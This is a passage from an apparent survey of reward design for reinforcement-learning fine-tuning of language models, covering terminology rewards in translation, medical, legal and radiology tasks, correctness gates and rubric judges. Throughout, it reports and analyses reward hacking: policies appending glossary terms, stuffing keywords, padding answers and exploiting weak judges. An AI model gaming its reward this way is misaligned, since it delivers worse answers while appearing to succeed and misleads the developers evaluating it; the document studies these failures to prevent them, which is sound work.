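CLASE-Mix is also the ten-point scale on which imitation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 3.08 to 7.32 in Cai and colleagues' study. The model imitated the answers that the Style program had ranked highest out of five from different models, rather than authentic judgments. The distance measure may therefore account for much of the gain, but the paper has no run that imitates randomly chosen answers, so it is hard to say how much.

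After imitation, GRPO with the learned reward model reached 8.54, while a second run that rewarded ROUGE overlap with a reference text reached 8.43. The 0.11 gap is small enough to be noise, and the learned reward model hardly improved the style more than simple overlap did. It is more practical, though, because it doesn't need a reference text for each prompt. The distance formula itself was never the GRPO reward, so we can't tell from these results what a policy would do if it could exploit the formula directly.

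In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They trained a model to rewrite news summaries for four reading levels, from elementary school to college. Their reward compares the TF-IDF profile of the rewritten text with that of a collection of texts at each level, and favors text closest to the target level. A second part of the reward favors keeping the original meaning.

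Compared with imitation alone, training with the reward reduced the average miss on a 100-point readability scale from 8.8 to 5.6 points. Word overlap with the source, a rough check on content, fell from 60.5 to 57.0. Some loss of overlap is unavoidable when a model replaces words, so this doesn't prove that meaning suffered. But in one example, produced by a version with an additional sentence-level reward, the advice changed along with the vocabulary: a review that recommends a pitcher of beer became a college-level text in which "it is imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager".

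### The missing test of legal substance

Cai and colleagues report gains in all three dimensions, with the average Element score rising from 57.78 to 66.66 and the overall Chain score from 53.55 to 56.40. But they explain in the appendix that they trained a separate policy for each dimension and tested it only on that dimension. They give no Element or Chain score for the policy trained on Style, so a lawyer can't tell from the published results whether it still gets the law right or has started citing the wrong statutes.

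In *Better Call Reward*, the same base model's accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent after training on surface features of legal writing, because most of its answers no longer stated a conclusion. The Style reward is a better design, and the model trained with it may well have kept its legal knowledge. Cai and colleagues could check by running that model on the Element and Chain tests they already have. Rewarding all three dimensions at once may be harder. When they merged their three reward models into one, accuracy on the style pairs dropped from 81.75 to 69.75 percent.

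*Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both form and substance for the same policy. Its GRPO reward for drafting Chinese judgments weights legal correctness at 0.6, professional form at 0.3 and the reasoning trace at 0.1. Form means similarity to the real judgment in the same case, so the reward does not specially favor irrelevant terms from other kinds of case.

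With a three-billion-parameter model, the full system wrote reasoning sections closer to the real ones than imitation alone did, and it also did better on most legal measures. The score for naming the right charges, which penalizes both wrong and missing ones, rose from 0.897 to 0.928, while the accuracy of fines fell from 0.497 to 0.486. The system found more of the applicable statutes, but the share of its citations that were correct fell from 72.9 to 69.1 percent. The full system also had a better search tool for statutes and earlier cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding form. It does show that a draft can look more like a real judgment while a larger share of its citations are wrong, which a style score alone would miss.

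## The case for paying only for terms the task calls for

A shared term list, like a shared professional profile, holds every answer to the same vocabulary regardless of the question. A third approach is to set the expected terms separately for each prompt, so that a term earns credit only if the source text, a glossary or a reference answer requires it.

Translation is the clearest case, because a technical term often has one right translation that a client or a profession has already settled. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, give the example of a Spanish-speaking programmer who opens a "pull request" and calls it by its English name. A translation system may instead write "solicitud de extracción", which the programmer would understand but which doesn't match the English label on the screen. A program can check for the right term without judging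 anyone's expertise.

### Finding the key words by alignment

TAT-R1, a translation model from Li and colleagues at Tencent, is trained using word alignment and needs no glossary. A program links each word in the source sentence to the word that translates it, both in a reference translation and in the model's own translation. It keeps only the links for nouns, because a noun usually has fewer good translations than a conjunction or a whole clause. Li and colleagues build three rewards from these links.

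The main one scores the nouns that the model translates as the reference does:

answer-word reward = matching noun links / (words in source + words in output)

Suppose a source sentence has 20 words, and the model's 20-word translation translates five nouns the same way the reference does. The reward is 5/40, or 0.125. If the model pads its translation to 40 words, the reward falls to 5/60, or 0.083. Li and colleagues included the output's length to discourage such padding.

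The order reward is the share of pairs of linked nouns in the reference that appear in the same order in the translation. If the reference has the nouns A, B and C, the pairs are AB, AC and BC. A translation that leaves out A and then adds it at the end has the order B, C, A, so it preserves only BC and scores 1/3. Few term rewards depend on where a term appears. This one does, but it also penalizes a good translation that rearranges the sentence, which is the kind of strictness Li and colleagues criticize in other measures.

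The reasoning reward scores the text the model writes before its answer. The score is the share of the reference's noun links whose source word and translation both appear in that text. With this reward, the model began to discuss how to translate particular words, whereas without it the reasoning tended to be filler, such as a statement that the translation should be accurate.

Li and colleagues add these rewards to COMET, a learned score for how well a translation preserves meaning. They give the answer-word reward a weight of 1 and the other two weights of 0.1. For a 20-word sentence with three nouns, a policy that has left out one noun gains about 0.02 by adding it at the end and about 0.09 by putting it where the reference translation has it.

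They trained the model on 16,124 Chinese–English pairs and tested its terminology on 500 English–German pairs. The table also includes scores from COMET-Kiwi, a learned quality metric that needs no reference translation, and results from a run that used BLEU as the reward. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference.

| Reward used in training | Terms correct (%) | COMET-Kiwi |
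|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.29 | 67.05 |
| COMET | 54.42 | 70.26 |
| COMET and BLEU | 54.91 | 66.49 |
| COMET and answer words | 55.57 | 71.33 |
| COMET, answer words and order | 55.73 | 72.04 |
| COMET and all three alignment rewards | 56.42 | 73.82 |

Adding the three alignment rewards to COMET raised terminology accuracy by two points. Li and colleagues give no margin of error, and the order reward's 0.16-point gain is too small to mean much on a test of this size.

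General translation did not suffer. The average of three quality measures rose from 60.44 to 63.33 for Chinese to English and from 61.49 to 64.56 for English to Chinese. Most of that gain came from the COMET reward, which raised the averages to 62.80 and 63.78 without the alignment rewards. Adding the alignment rewards increased overlap with the reference but slightly lowered both learned quality scores. Rewarding overlap with the whole reference lowered quality more. With BLEU in the reward, COMET-Kiwi for English to Chinese was 71.33, compared with 75.57 for the full TAT-R1 reward. This supports rewarding only the words whose translation the source text determines.

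Tencent soon used the answer-word idea in a larger system. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model for 33 languages, trained with GRPO on two general quality scores and the alignment reward. Late in training, models tended to produce repetitive output, which could make training collapse, so the developers added a penalty for repeated patterns. They don't identify what caused the repetition. The alignment reward is an unlikely cause, since repeating a noun lengthens the output and shouldn't add a match. When the developers later trained a model to merge several draft translations, they kept the repetition penalty but left out the alignment reward.

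Alignment can also make other rewards harder to game. *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds it to a GRPO reward to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in learned quality scores.

### Paying for the terms in a glossary

When a client supplies a glossary, the required terms are already in the prompt. Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, use a simple reward for this case:

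term reward = required target terms found in the output / term pairs in the glossary

This is term coverage, except that a prompt without a glossary automatically gets 1. Liu and colleagues gave the term reward and BLEU equal weight. They trained two four-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, by imitation on 30,000 sentence pairs and then with GRPO on 3,000 more. These are the results for translation from English, before and after GRPO:

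| Model and target language | Terms matched, before | Terms matched, after | COMET-Kiwi, before | COMET-Kiwi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, German | 0.554 | 0.705 | 0.776 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3, Spanish | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3, Russian | 0.414 | 0.555 | 0.794 | 0.739 |
| Gemma3, German | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.792 | 0.787 |
| Gemma3, Spanish | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Gemma3, Russian | 0.399 | 0.467 | 0.804 | 0.801 |

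Gemma3 learned to follow the glossary with almost no loss of translation quality, while Qwen3's translations became clearly worse. The decline seems to come from how Qwen3 fits the terms into its sentences, because its German score without a glossary fell only from 0.790 to 0.776. When the glossary contained ordinary words picked at random from the source, Qwen3 matched 96 percent of them and its quality score fell from 0.774 to 0.691. Liu and colleagues print none of these translations, so it is hard to say whether Qwen3 reworked its sentences to fit the terms or just attached them.

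The formula rewards a term whether it is used correctly or just tacked on, because it checks only that the term occurs somewhere in the output. Suppose a glossary requires two terms and a translation contains one of them, which gives a term reward of 0.5. Adding the other term at the end raises the reward to 1, just as using it in the right sentence would.

BLEU hardly penalizes this. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference, with a deduction if the output is too short. If the translation matches on 24 of 40 single words, 16 of 39 pairs, 11 of 38 triples and 8 of 37 sequences of four, its BLEU score is 0.352. The reference also contains the appended term, so the term's two words and the pair they form count as new matches. Appending the term therefore gains the policy 0.5 and lowers BLEU by only 0.005,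 to 0.347.

Garcia Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2025), in *Terminology-Constrained Translation from Monolingual Data using GRPO*, use the same coverage formula and warn that a policy could copy out the glossary without translating anything. They pair the formula with COMET-Kiwi instead of BLEU. When they trained one model without COMET-Kiwi in the reward, term coverage rose about as fast as before, but the COMET-Kiwi score dropped rapidly after the first few steps. They had set the KL coefficient to zero, so no KL penalty slowed the decline.

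With both parts in place, that model's term accuracy rose from 0.54–0.66 to 0.84–0.90 across three target languages, and its translation quality improved in all three. A second model made similar gains in terminology but lost a little quality in Russian. So scoring the whole translation can keep a coverage reward from ruining it, although a model may still earn reward by appending a single term. The terms are also less certain than those in a client's glossary, because the program picks up to five phrases from each source text and another model translates each phrase in isolation. The reward may therefore favor a translation that is wrong in context.

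Another remedy is to withhold the whole reward from suspicious output. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for the translation of culturally specific names, using a program that searches the output for the expected name. The policy earns nothing unless its output has the right format and a reasonable length. Without these conditions, the policy listed keywords and its output grew enormously. A length limit can stop a long list, but one extra name at the end would still fit.

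*TermJudge* (2026), a metric for testing translations of whole documents, checks placement more directly. It finds each occurrence of a term in the source, uses a language model to pick out the words that translate it, and judges them in context. An appended term doesn't translate any occurrence, so it should get no reward. The drawback for training is that a language model has to run on every sampled answer.

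### When the required term is the wrong word

Exact matching can also reject a correct translation. In a sample from the terminology task at WMT (2026), an annual machine translation conference, the glossary gives "wał rozrządu" as the Polish for "camshaft". The translation correctly uses "wału rozrządu", because the sentence requires a different case ending. A reward based on exact matching would give this translation no credit for the term, but would reward the glossary form, which is ungrammatical here. The organizers planned to measure the grammar of terms separately. Liao and Melero account for the problem in their training data by listing terms in dictionary form while leaving the translations inflected.

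A glossary can require a sentence that an editor would reject. Liao and Melero found one that gives the same Polish term for "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a faithful translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" has to name the same part twice. When they used a different word the second time, COMET-Kiwi scored the translation 0.13 higher. If a developer rewards both quality and terminology, the two rewards then push the policy toward different translations.

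Perfect coverage may not be the right target. In the official results for English to Polish, the reference translation used 93.6 percent of the required terms, while one system used 97.2 percent. A score above the reference's means the system followed the glossary more rigidly than the reference translator did.

### Decoy entries in the glossary

Real glossaries often cover much more than the document being translated, so a model has to recognize which entries apply. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere trained a translation model to do this using direct preference optimization. This method raises the probability of the better of two texts relative to the worse one and needs no numerical reward.

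To make each pair of texts, a language model finds the named entities in a document and proposes a different but equally valid translation for each. It then swaps these into the reference translation, changing nothing else. The new terms form the glossary, the rewritten translation is the preferred text, and the original is the rejected one. Because only the terms differ, the model being trained can't learn to favor the preferred text for its fluency or length.

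As Kocmi and colleagues point out, a model that blindly copied every glossary entry would do well on such data. They therefore add decoys to the glossary for half the documents. A decoy is a word or phrase related to the document's topic that doesn't occur in the document. One language model proposes the decoys, a program removes any that appear in the source or either translation, and a second check by a language model rejects inflected forms, compounds and transliterations. Decoys never outnumber genuine entries, and the prompt warns that some entries may not be relevant.

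The preferred translation thus leaves part of the glossary unused, and the model learns that this is acceptable. But the rejected translation has no decoys either, so the pair never directly penalizes copying one. Adding a third version that contains the decoys, and marking it as worse, would train the model more strongly not to copy them.

Decoys would backfire in a plain coverage reward. If a glossary has four genuine entries and four decoys, and the formula counts all eight, a correct translation scores 4/8 and one that copies every entry scores 8/8. The reward program needs a list of the decoys so that it can leave them out of the expected terms and deduct points for any that the policy uses.

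Cohere's model scored 89.7 on terminology, compared with 68.7 for Command A+, a general-purpose model built on the same foundation. The decoys may have contributed little to this difference. The test counts only terms that occur in the source, so copying irrelevant ones doesn't lower a model's score, and the two models differ in much more than this dataset. Several general-purpose models scored higher than Cohere's, including Gemma 4 31B with 92.1.

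A program can also remove the irrelevant entries before the model sees them. Liao and Melero split each document into chunks of about 500 words and give the model only the entries whose source term occurs in the chunk. This removes most decoys without any training, but the search can miss a term that appears in an unexpected inflected form.

Their model also suggests that teaching terminology may not require reinforcement learning. They trained it by imitation, using only examples in which an earlier version had missed at least one required term. On the 2025 test, it used 94.0 percent of the required terms, compared with 91.3 percent for the system that Garcia Gilabert and colleagues had trained with GRPO, and its overall translation score was also higher. The two systems also differ in their other training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

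In a separate experiment, the amount of data was fixed and only the choice of examples varied. Accuracy was 78.7 percent when the model trained only on terms it already translated as required, and 89.9 percent when every example contained a term it had missed. Choosing examples with missed terms should also help GRPO, because a coverage reward gives every answer in a group the same score if all of them already use the required terms.

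### Matching medical concepts

For medical answers, which have no source sentence to align with, a reference answer can supply the required terms. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, compare the model's answer with the reference by concept instead of by word. They use the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary that gives every concept a code. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share one code, while the blood thinners heparin and warfarin have different ones. A program finds the codes in both texts and calculates how far the two sets overlap.

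Precision is the share of the answer's concepts that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's concepts that appear in the answer. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared concepts / (concepts in answer + concepts in reference)

Suppose the reference has five concepts and the answer names four of them and nothing else. Precision is 4/4, recall is 4/5, and F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. If the policy adds five concepts that aren't in the reference, recall stays at 4/5, but precision falls to 4/9 and F1 to 8/14, or 0.57. A coverage reward would have stayed at 0.8. The main advantage of F1 over the glossary reward is that irrelevant terms lower the score.

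The penalty is weaker when the policy is doing badly. An answer with five concepts, two of them in a reference of five, has an F1 of 4/10, or 0.4. A sixth concept raises this to 6/11, or 0.55, if it is in the reference, and lowers it to 4/11, or 0.36, if it isn't. Adding a concept therefore raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than one in five, or, in general, more than half the current F1. On hard questions, this encourages the policy to name several plausible diagnoses or drugs where a doctor would want one.

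The reward also doesn't penalize surplus synonyms. A policy can write all three names for a heart attack without changing F1, because they add only one code to the set. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports that in emotion recognition, a reward that ignored surplus synonyms led a model to write long lists of emotion words.

Tanna and Jindal weight concept overlap at 0.3, a judge model's score for accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety at 0.6, and a consistency term that penalizes padding and repetition at 0.1. The judge gives a probability for each grade from 0 to 5. Its part of the reward is meant to favor answers it confidently grades high, but the published formula measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. Taken literally, it rewards a certain 0 as much as a certain 5.

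They tested the reward on 500 medical exam questions, which the models answered in their own words. With Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the results were:

| Training | Exact match | Word overlap with reference (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| Concept overlap, no judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Judge, no concept overlap | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Full reward | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Concept overlap without the judge did worse than imitation, so it can't serve as the main reward. Adding it to the judge improved both measures, but the gain of about three points in exact matches isn't statistically significant, and neither is the gain over imitation. The rise in word overlap from 0.145 to 0.202 is more reliable. However, the two measures are inconsistent. An exact match has a word overlap of 1, so 70 percent exact matches would make the average overlap at least 0.70. Perhaps the program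 counts any answer that contains the reference text as an exact match.

A smaller Llama model also improved with the full reward, from 0.570 to 0.650 on exact matches. Every GRPO run on the larger Qwen2.5-7B collapsed, which Tanna and Jindal attribute to how their setup applied the KL penalty. That model reached 0.775 with imitation alone.

They expect concept overlap to be harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but they leave an adversarial test to later work. A policy could learn to exploit the program that assigns the codes by favoring phrases the program recognizes easily. On a labeled clinical sample, the program's precision was 0.78 and its recall 0.67, so about one code in five was wrong and a third of the concepts were missed.

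### Negation and relations

Even a perfect set of codes captures little of what an answer claims. "Stop heparin and start warfarin" and "Stop warfarin and start heparin" contain the same drugs, so they could get the same score. A bare set of codes also can't distinguish "pneumonia" from "no pneumonia". Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that an answer with all the right concepts in a nonsensical order still scores well, which is why they keep the judge.

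Radiology has rewards that address part of this problem using RadGraph, a program that extracts the clinical entities in a report, labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain, and records relations such as a finding's location. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages three scores that compare the generated report with a reference report. The Simple score requires an entity to have the same text and label in both. The Partial score also checks whether the entity has any relation leading to another entity. The Complete score checks the type of relation and the entity it leads to.

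The labels catch a missing "no", but the average penalizes wrong relations only lightly. Suppose the reference describes an opacity in the lung and a fracture in a rib, and the model swaps the two locations. Every entity still has the right text and label, and both findings still have a location, so the Simple and Partial scores stay at 1. Only the Complete score falls, and even if it fell to 0, the average would be 0.67. Giving the Complete score more weight would fix this, but the model would then get less partial credit early in training.

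Checking relations hasn't made such rewards safe to use on their own. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards for report writing. Three improved every measure of quality, but the fourth, based on RadGraph F1, improved only its own score and led to very short reports. *REVA-PO* (2026) notes that a string of common medical keywords can get a higher RadGraph score than a readable, more useful report, because the program can find entities in ungrammatical text. Models trained on a version of BLEU did better on the other measures of language and clinical accuracy, even though BLEU contains no medical knowledge. This is probably because matching longer word sequences forces the policy to write sentences.

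## The case for judging substance and paying nothing for terms alone

Developers can also leave terms out of the score and reward only content that is correct and relevant to the question. The model should then still use professional terms where the content depends on them. A correct diagnosis of chest pain can hardly avoid naming the disease, so a reward for correctness already covers the name. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" receive the same score because both are correct.

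Such a reward doesn't account for jobs where the exact wording matters, like an accident plan that several crews must read the same way. For these, developers can add a gate, a rule that gives a secondary reward, here for wording, only if the answer meets a primary condition such as correctness.

### How a gate changes what the model learns

*QuarkMedSearch* compares training a medical search agent with and without a gate that withholds credit for format unless the answer is correct. Without the gate, correctness stalled, and the model learned to force out an answer before it ran out of space, even a wrong one, because good formatting still earned something. With the gate, a correct answer earned 1 in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong one, and a wrong answer earned 0. Format and correctness then both rose.

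The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain the difference. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong and two are well formatted. Without a gate, the rewards differ only because of format, so GRPO gives the well-formatted pair an advantage of 1 and the other pair −1. With the gate, all four earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If all four answers are correct, the gated rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are again 1 and −1. The policy still learns format at full strength, but only from questions it can already answer.

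Verma used a softer gate for a search agent whose answers could be partly right:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of secondary rewards)

F1 measures correctness here, and sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Secondary rewards totaling 0.2 add 0.146 to a fully correct answer, 0.062 to one with an F1 of 0.5, and nothing to one with an F1 of 0. The secondary part also includes a penalty, which the gate switches off for wrong answers, so a developer who wants to penalize term stuffing in every answer should keep that penalty outside the gate.

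### Why a small weight is not enough

A developer might hope to get the same protection by giving the secondary reward a low weight. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyze this with a simple model in which the policy chooses between a shortcut and a careful attempt. The shortcut always earns the secondary reward and is correct with probability η. The careful attempt earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise has a probability ρ of being correct without the secondary reward. If correctness is worth 1 and the secondary reward is worth w, the expected rewards are:

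shortcut = η + w

careful attempt = η × (1 + w) + (1 − η) × ρ

The shortcut's expected reward exceeds the careful attempt's by (1 − η) × (w − ρ), so the shortcut earns more whenever w exceeds ρ. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.2 for vocabulary, w is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The shortcut then earns more on any question where ρ is below about 0.29, so a weight that is safe on easy questions can be unsafe on hard ones. A gate reduces the shortcut's expected reward to η × (1 + w), which is less than the careful attempt earns as long as that attempt has any chance of succeeding.

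Li and colleagues prove that when the two rewards count equally, an idealized form of GRPO ends up taking the shortcut even if the policy starts out favoring the careful attempt. In their experiments, lowering the weight on the secondary reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. When they added a brevity reward to the correctness reward, a four-billion-parameter model solved 22.0 percent of problems in at least one of four attempts. With a gate, it solved 58.1 percent, and its answers were still 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone.

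### How far the lesson carries over to vocabulary

The secondary reward in QuarkMedSearch was for format, not vocabulary. A closer comparison is a reward for how well reasoned an answer seems, since good reasoning, like expert wording, can make a wrong answer look right. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained a model on mathematical proofs with such a reward. A correct proof earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, while a gate gave wrong proofs 0. Accuracy was 45.65 percent with this gate, 41.30 percent with a softer one and 39.13 percent with none. These differences amount to only a few proofs, since just 46 problems were left for testing and the three figures correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct proofs. But without a gate, the judge model gave 34.2 percent of the wrong proofs at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning, so the model being trained could earn reward for wrong proofs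 that seemed well reasoned.

The lesson should hold only partly for vocabulary, because a gate prevents expert terms from being rewarded in a wrong answer but doesn't prevent term stuffing in a correct one. Format is either right or wrong, so a well-formatted answer has nothing more to gain, whereas term density can keep rising. If four correct answers have term densities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 and otherwise score the same, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, however small the weight on vocabulary. A yes-or-no check for the few terms the task requires would be a safer secondary reward, because it gives nothing extra once those terms are there.

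Expert terms are also easier to combine with a correct answer than brevity is. This means η is close to 1 in the model above and the shortcut has little lead, so a vocabulary reward is less likely to train the policy away from correctness. The greater risk is padding, which a gate on correctness does not prevent.

A gate also needs a way to judge whether the answer is correct. Each QuarkMedSearch question has one short answer that a judge can compare with a reference, but a legal opinion or an accident plan has no such answer. QuarkMedSearch also did not score terminology during reinforcement learning. Its developers used a rubric (a written list of criteria) that covered standard medical terminology to choose examples for the model to imitate, and any factual error set an example's score for factual rigor to 0.

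### When the judge is wrong, and when the rubric is

For open questions, developers usually have a judge model check the answer against a rubric and add up the points. The main objection to judging substance is that the judge can also give points for merely mentioning what the rubric asks for. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls this surface pattern matching. The policy repeats the rubric's keywords without doing the work they describe, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety.

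Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of failure: a judge that misapplies the rubric, and a rubric that leaves out important faults. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers without influencing the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share of them, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected:

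| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was therefore unearned. The true figures may be higher, because a credit stood if even one panel member dissented. Larger policies didn't help, since the unearned share in medicine rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

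Both judges made similar kinds of errors. In 36.0 percent of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, and in 34.6 percent the judge credited something the answer had left unstated. In the remaining 29.4 percent the match was too loose. Most of these, 21.1 percent of all cases, involved a judge that checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, which is much the same mistake that word matching makes. For example, the judge might credit an answer that discusses blood thinners when the criterion requires saying when to stop them.

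Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can favor a worse answer. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6 percent depended on whether they were correct or avoided a fault. A term-coverage reward creates the same incentive, but for including words rather than facts and disclaimers. Their evidence for the link is a correlation. The panel also consists of language models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each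 other.

### What it pays to name an item

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the reward for a mere mention directly, before any training. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains, edited them, and scored them again with the rubric reward. One edit named a checklist item without analyzing it. Another added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. They then trained a model in each domain and measured how the appropriateness of its answers changed. Appropriateness here is the average pass rate on four criteria: dealing with the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. All figures in the table except the percentages are in points out of 100:

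| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance | Naming as a share of substance | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | Not detectable | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | Not detectable | −11.2 |

In medicine, naming only the general topic scored no points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by just 0.9 points. An answer that dropped its key advice but named one more item would therefore probably score higher. A policy that learns to do this behaves much like one trained on a term list, even though a language model reads every answer.

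The science results show that criteria can avoid rewarding terms alone by requiring work, such as deriving a threshold energy. With these criteria, 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. But appropriateness still fell, because the policy could earn points with real substance that nobody had asked for. Rewarding naming is therefore only part of the problem, even in medicine, where unrequested substance earned three times as much as naming. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

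A separate medical test used criteria written by physicians and held out from training. The score on the ordinary rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

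### Making criteria stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a protocol-level rubric as the remedy. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one description. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the requirements in that group. Each description also has a failure clause, which names a fault that forfeits the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

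One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, including a weight of 7 for describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury. In a weighted sum, that description earns 7/233, or 0.03, regardless of the rest of the answer. The new rubric has four groups: recognizing an emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). If whiplash belongs under possible causes, describing it earns nothing unless the answer also meets every other requirement in that group, in which case the whole group earns 118/233, or 0.51.

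The instructions for writing these rubrics forbid criteria that a judge could check by scanning for a keyword. In the car-accident rubric, an answer also loses the points for clear communication if it uses jargon without explaining it, whereas a vocabulary reward would add points for the jargon.

With the new rubrics, naming an item in medicine earned 6 percent as much as adding unrequested substance, down from 32 percent. Part of that drop is a real improvement, because the reward for naming fell from 7.3 points to 2.2. The rest came from a larger reward for unrequested substance, which rose from 22.7 points to about 37 (2.2 divided by 0.06).

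Training with protocol-level rubrics also did less damage. Appropriateness fell by 15.6 points in medicine, 3.7 in science and 0.3 in dialogue, and rose by 24.3 in writing. The model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the model trained with the ordinary rubric, and it also scored slightly higher on the ordinary rubric. Its reply about the feverish baby was half as long and met both criteria.

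Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them raised the physicians' score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the original loss. This qualifies Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because only the way of adding up the criteria had changed. But two thirds of the loss remained, so faults that the rubric doesn't mention may still account for much of it.

The grouping may not be necessary in medicine. When the judge read the whole original checklist and gave one overall score, the model reached 36.7, almost the same as with protocol-level rubrics. In science, by contrast, only the rewritten groups helped much. Adding a single criterion, that the answer stay within the question and suit the person asking, raised the ordinary rubric's result from 26.0 to 34.2. The judge marked this criterion unmet for 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers, and for 81.7 percent after the researchers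 inserted terms from the rubric. The criterion is unreliable, though, because a second judge found about half of the objections to the unedited answers unwarranted.

None of these rewards brought the model back to its untrained score of 54.1. Training it to imitate answers that had scored highest on a rubric out of six attempts worked better. The resulting model reached 66.3 on the physicians' criteria and scored about the same on the ordinary rubric as the protocol-level model. However, a larger model trained this way lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science. Language models did all the scoring, but the main judge's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 for an average physician.

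### Deducting points for wrong claims

An ordinary rubric gives no points for either a false statement or a missing one. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, then averaged the scores. An answer that gets two of three criteria right and one wrong scores 1/3, compared with 2/3 under binary scoring.

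Negative credit for wrong claims discourages unlikely guesses. Suppose the policy can add a claim that has a 30 percent chance of being right. With binary scoring, the claim adds 0.3 points on average, before dividing by the number of criteria. With negative credit, it adds 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. A guess then raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong, so naming several unlikely diagnoses in the hope of hitting one lowers the score on average.

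The average score on six medical tests was 51.51 with negative credit, which deducts points for errors, and 49.26 with binary scoring. The training reward was lower with negative credit, at about 0.75 compared with 0.78 to 0.80. Deductions lower the reward for any answer that contains an error, so the rewards alone don't show reward hacking under binary scoring, although Zhu and colleagues take the higher reward as a sign of it. The test results are better evidence, but half of the 2.25-point gain comes from one test, PubMedQA, on which both versions did worse than the untrained model. The average on three general tests fell from 64.69 to 62.96, and each version had only one training run.

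Negative credit works better against wrong terms than against useless ones. The judge marks content as wrong only if it is false, invented or contradictory, so a true but pointless mention of tachycardia loses no credit on the individual criteria. But each rubric also includes a general criterion for whether the response is appropriate, which might lower the score of a heavily padded answer.

### What a judge adds, and what it costs

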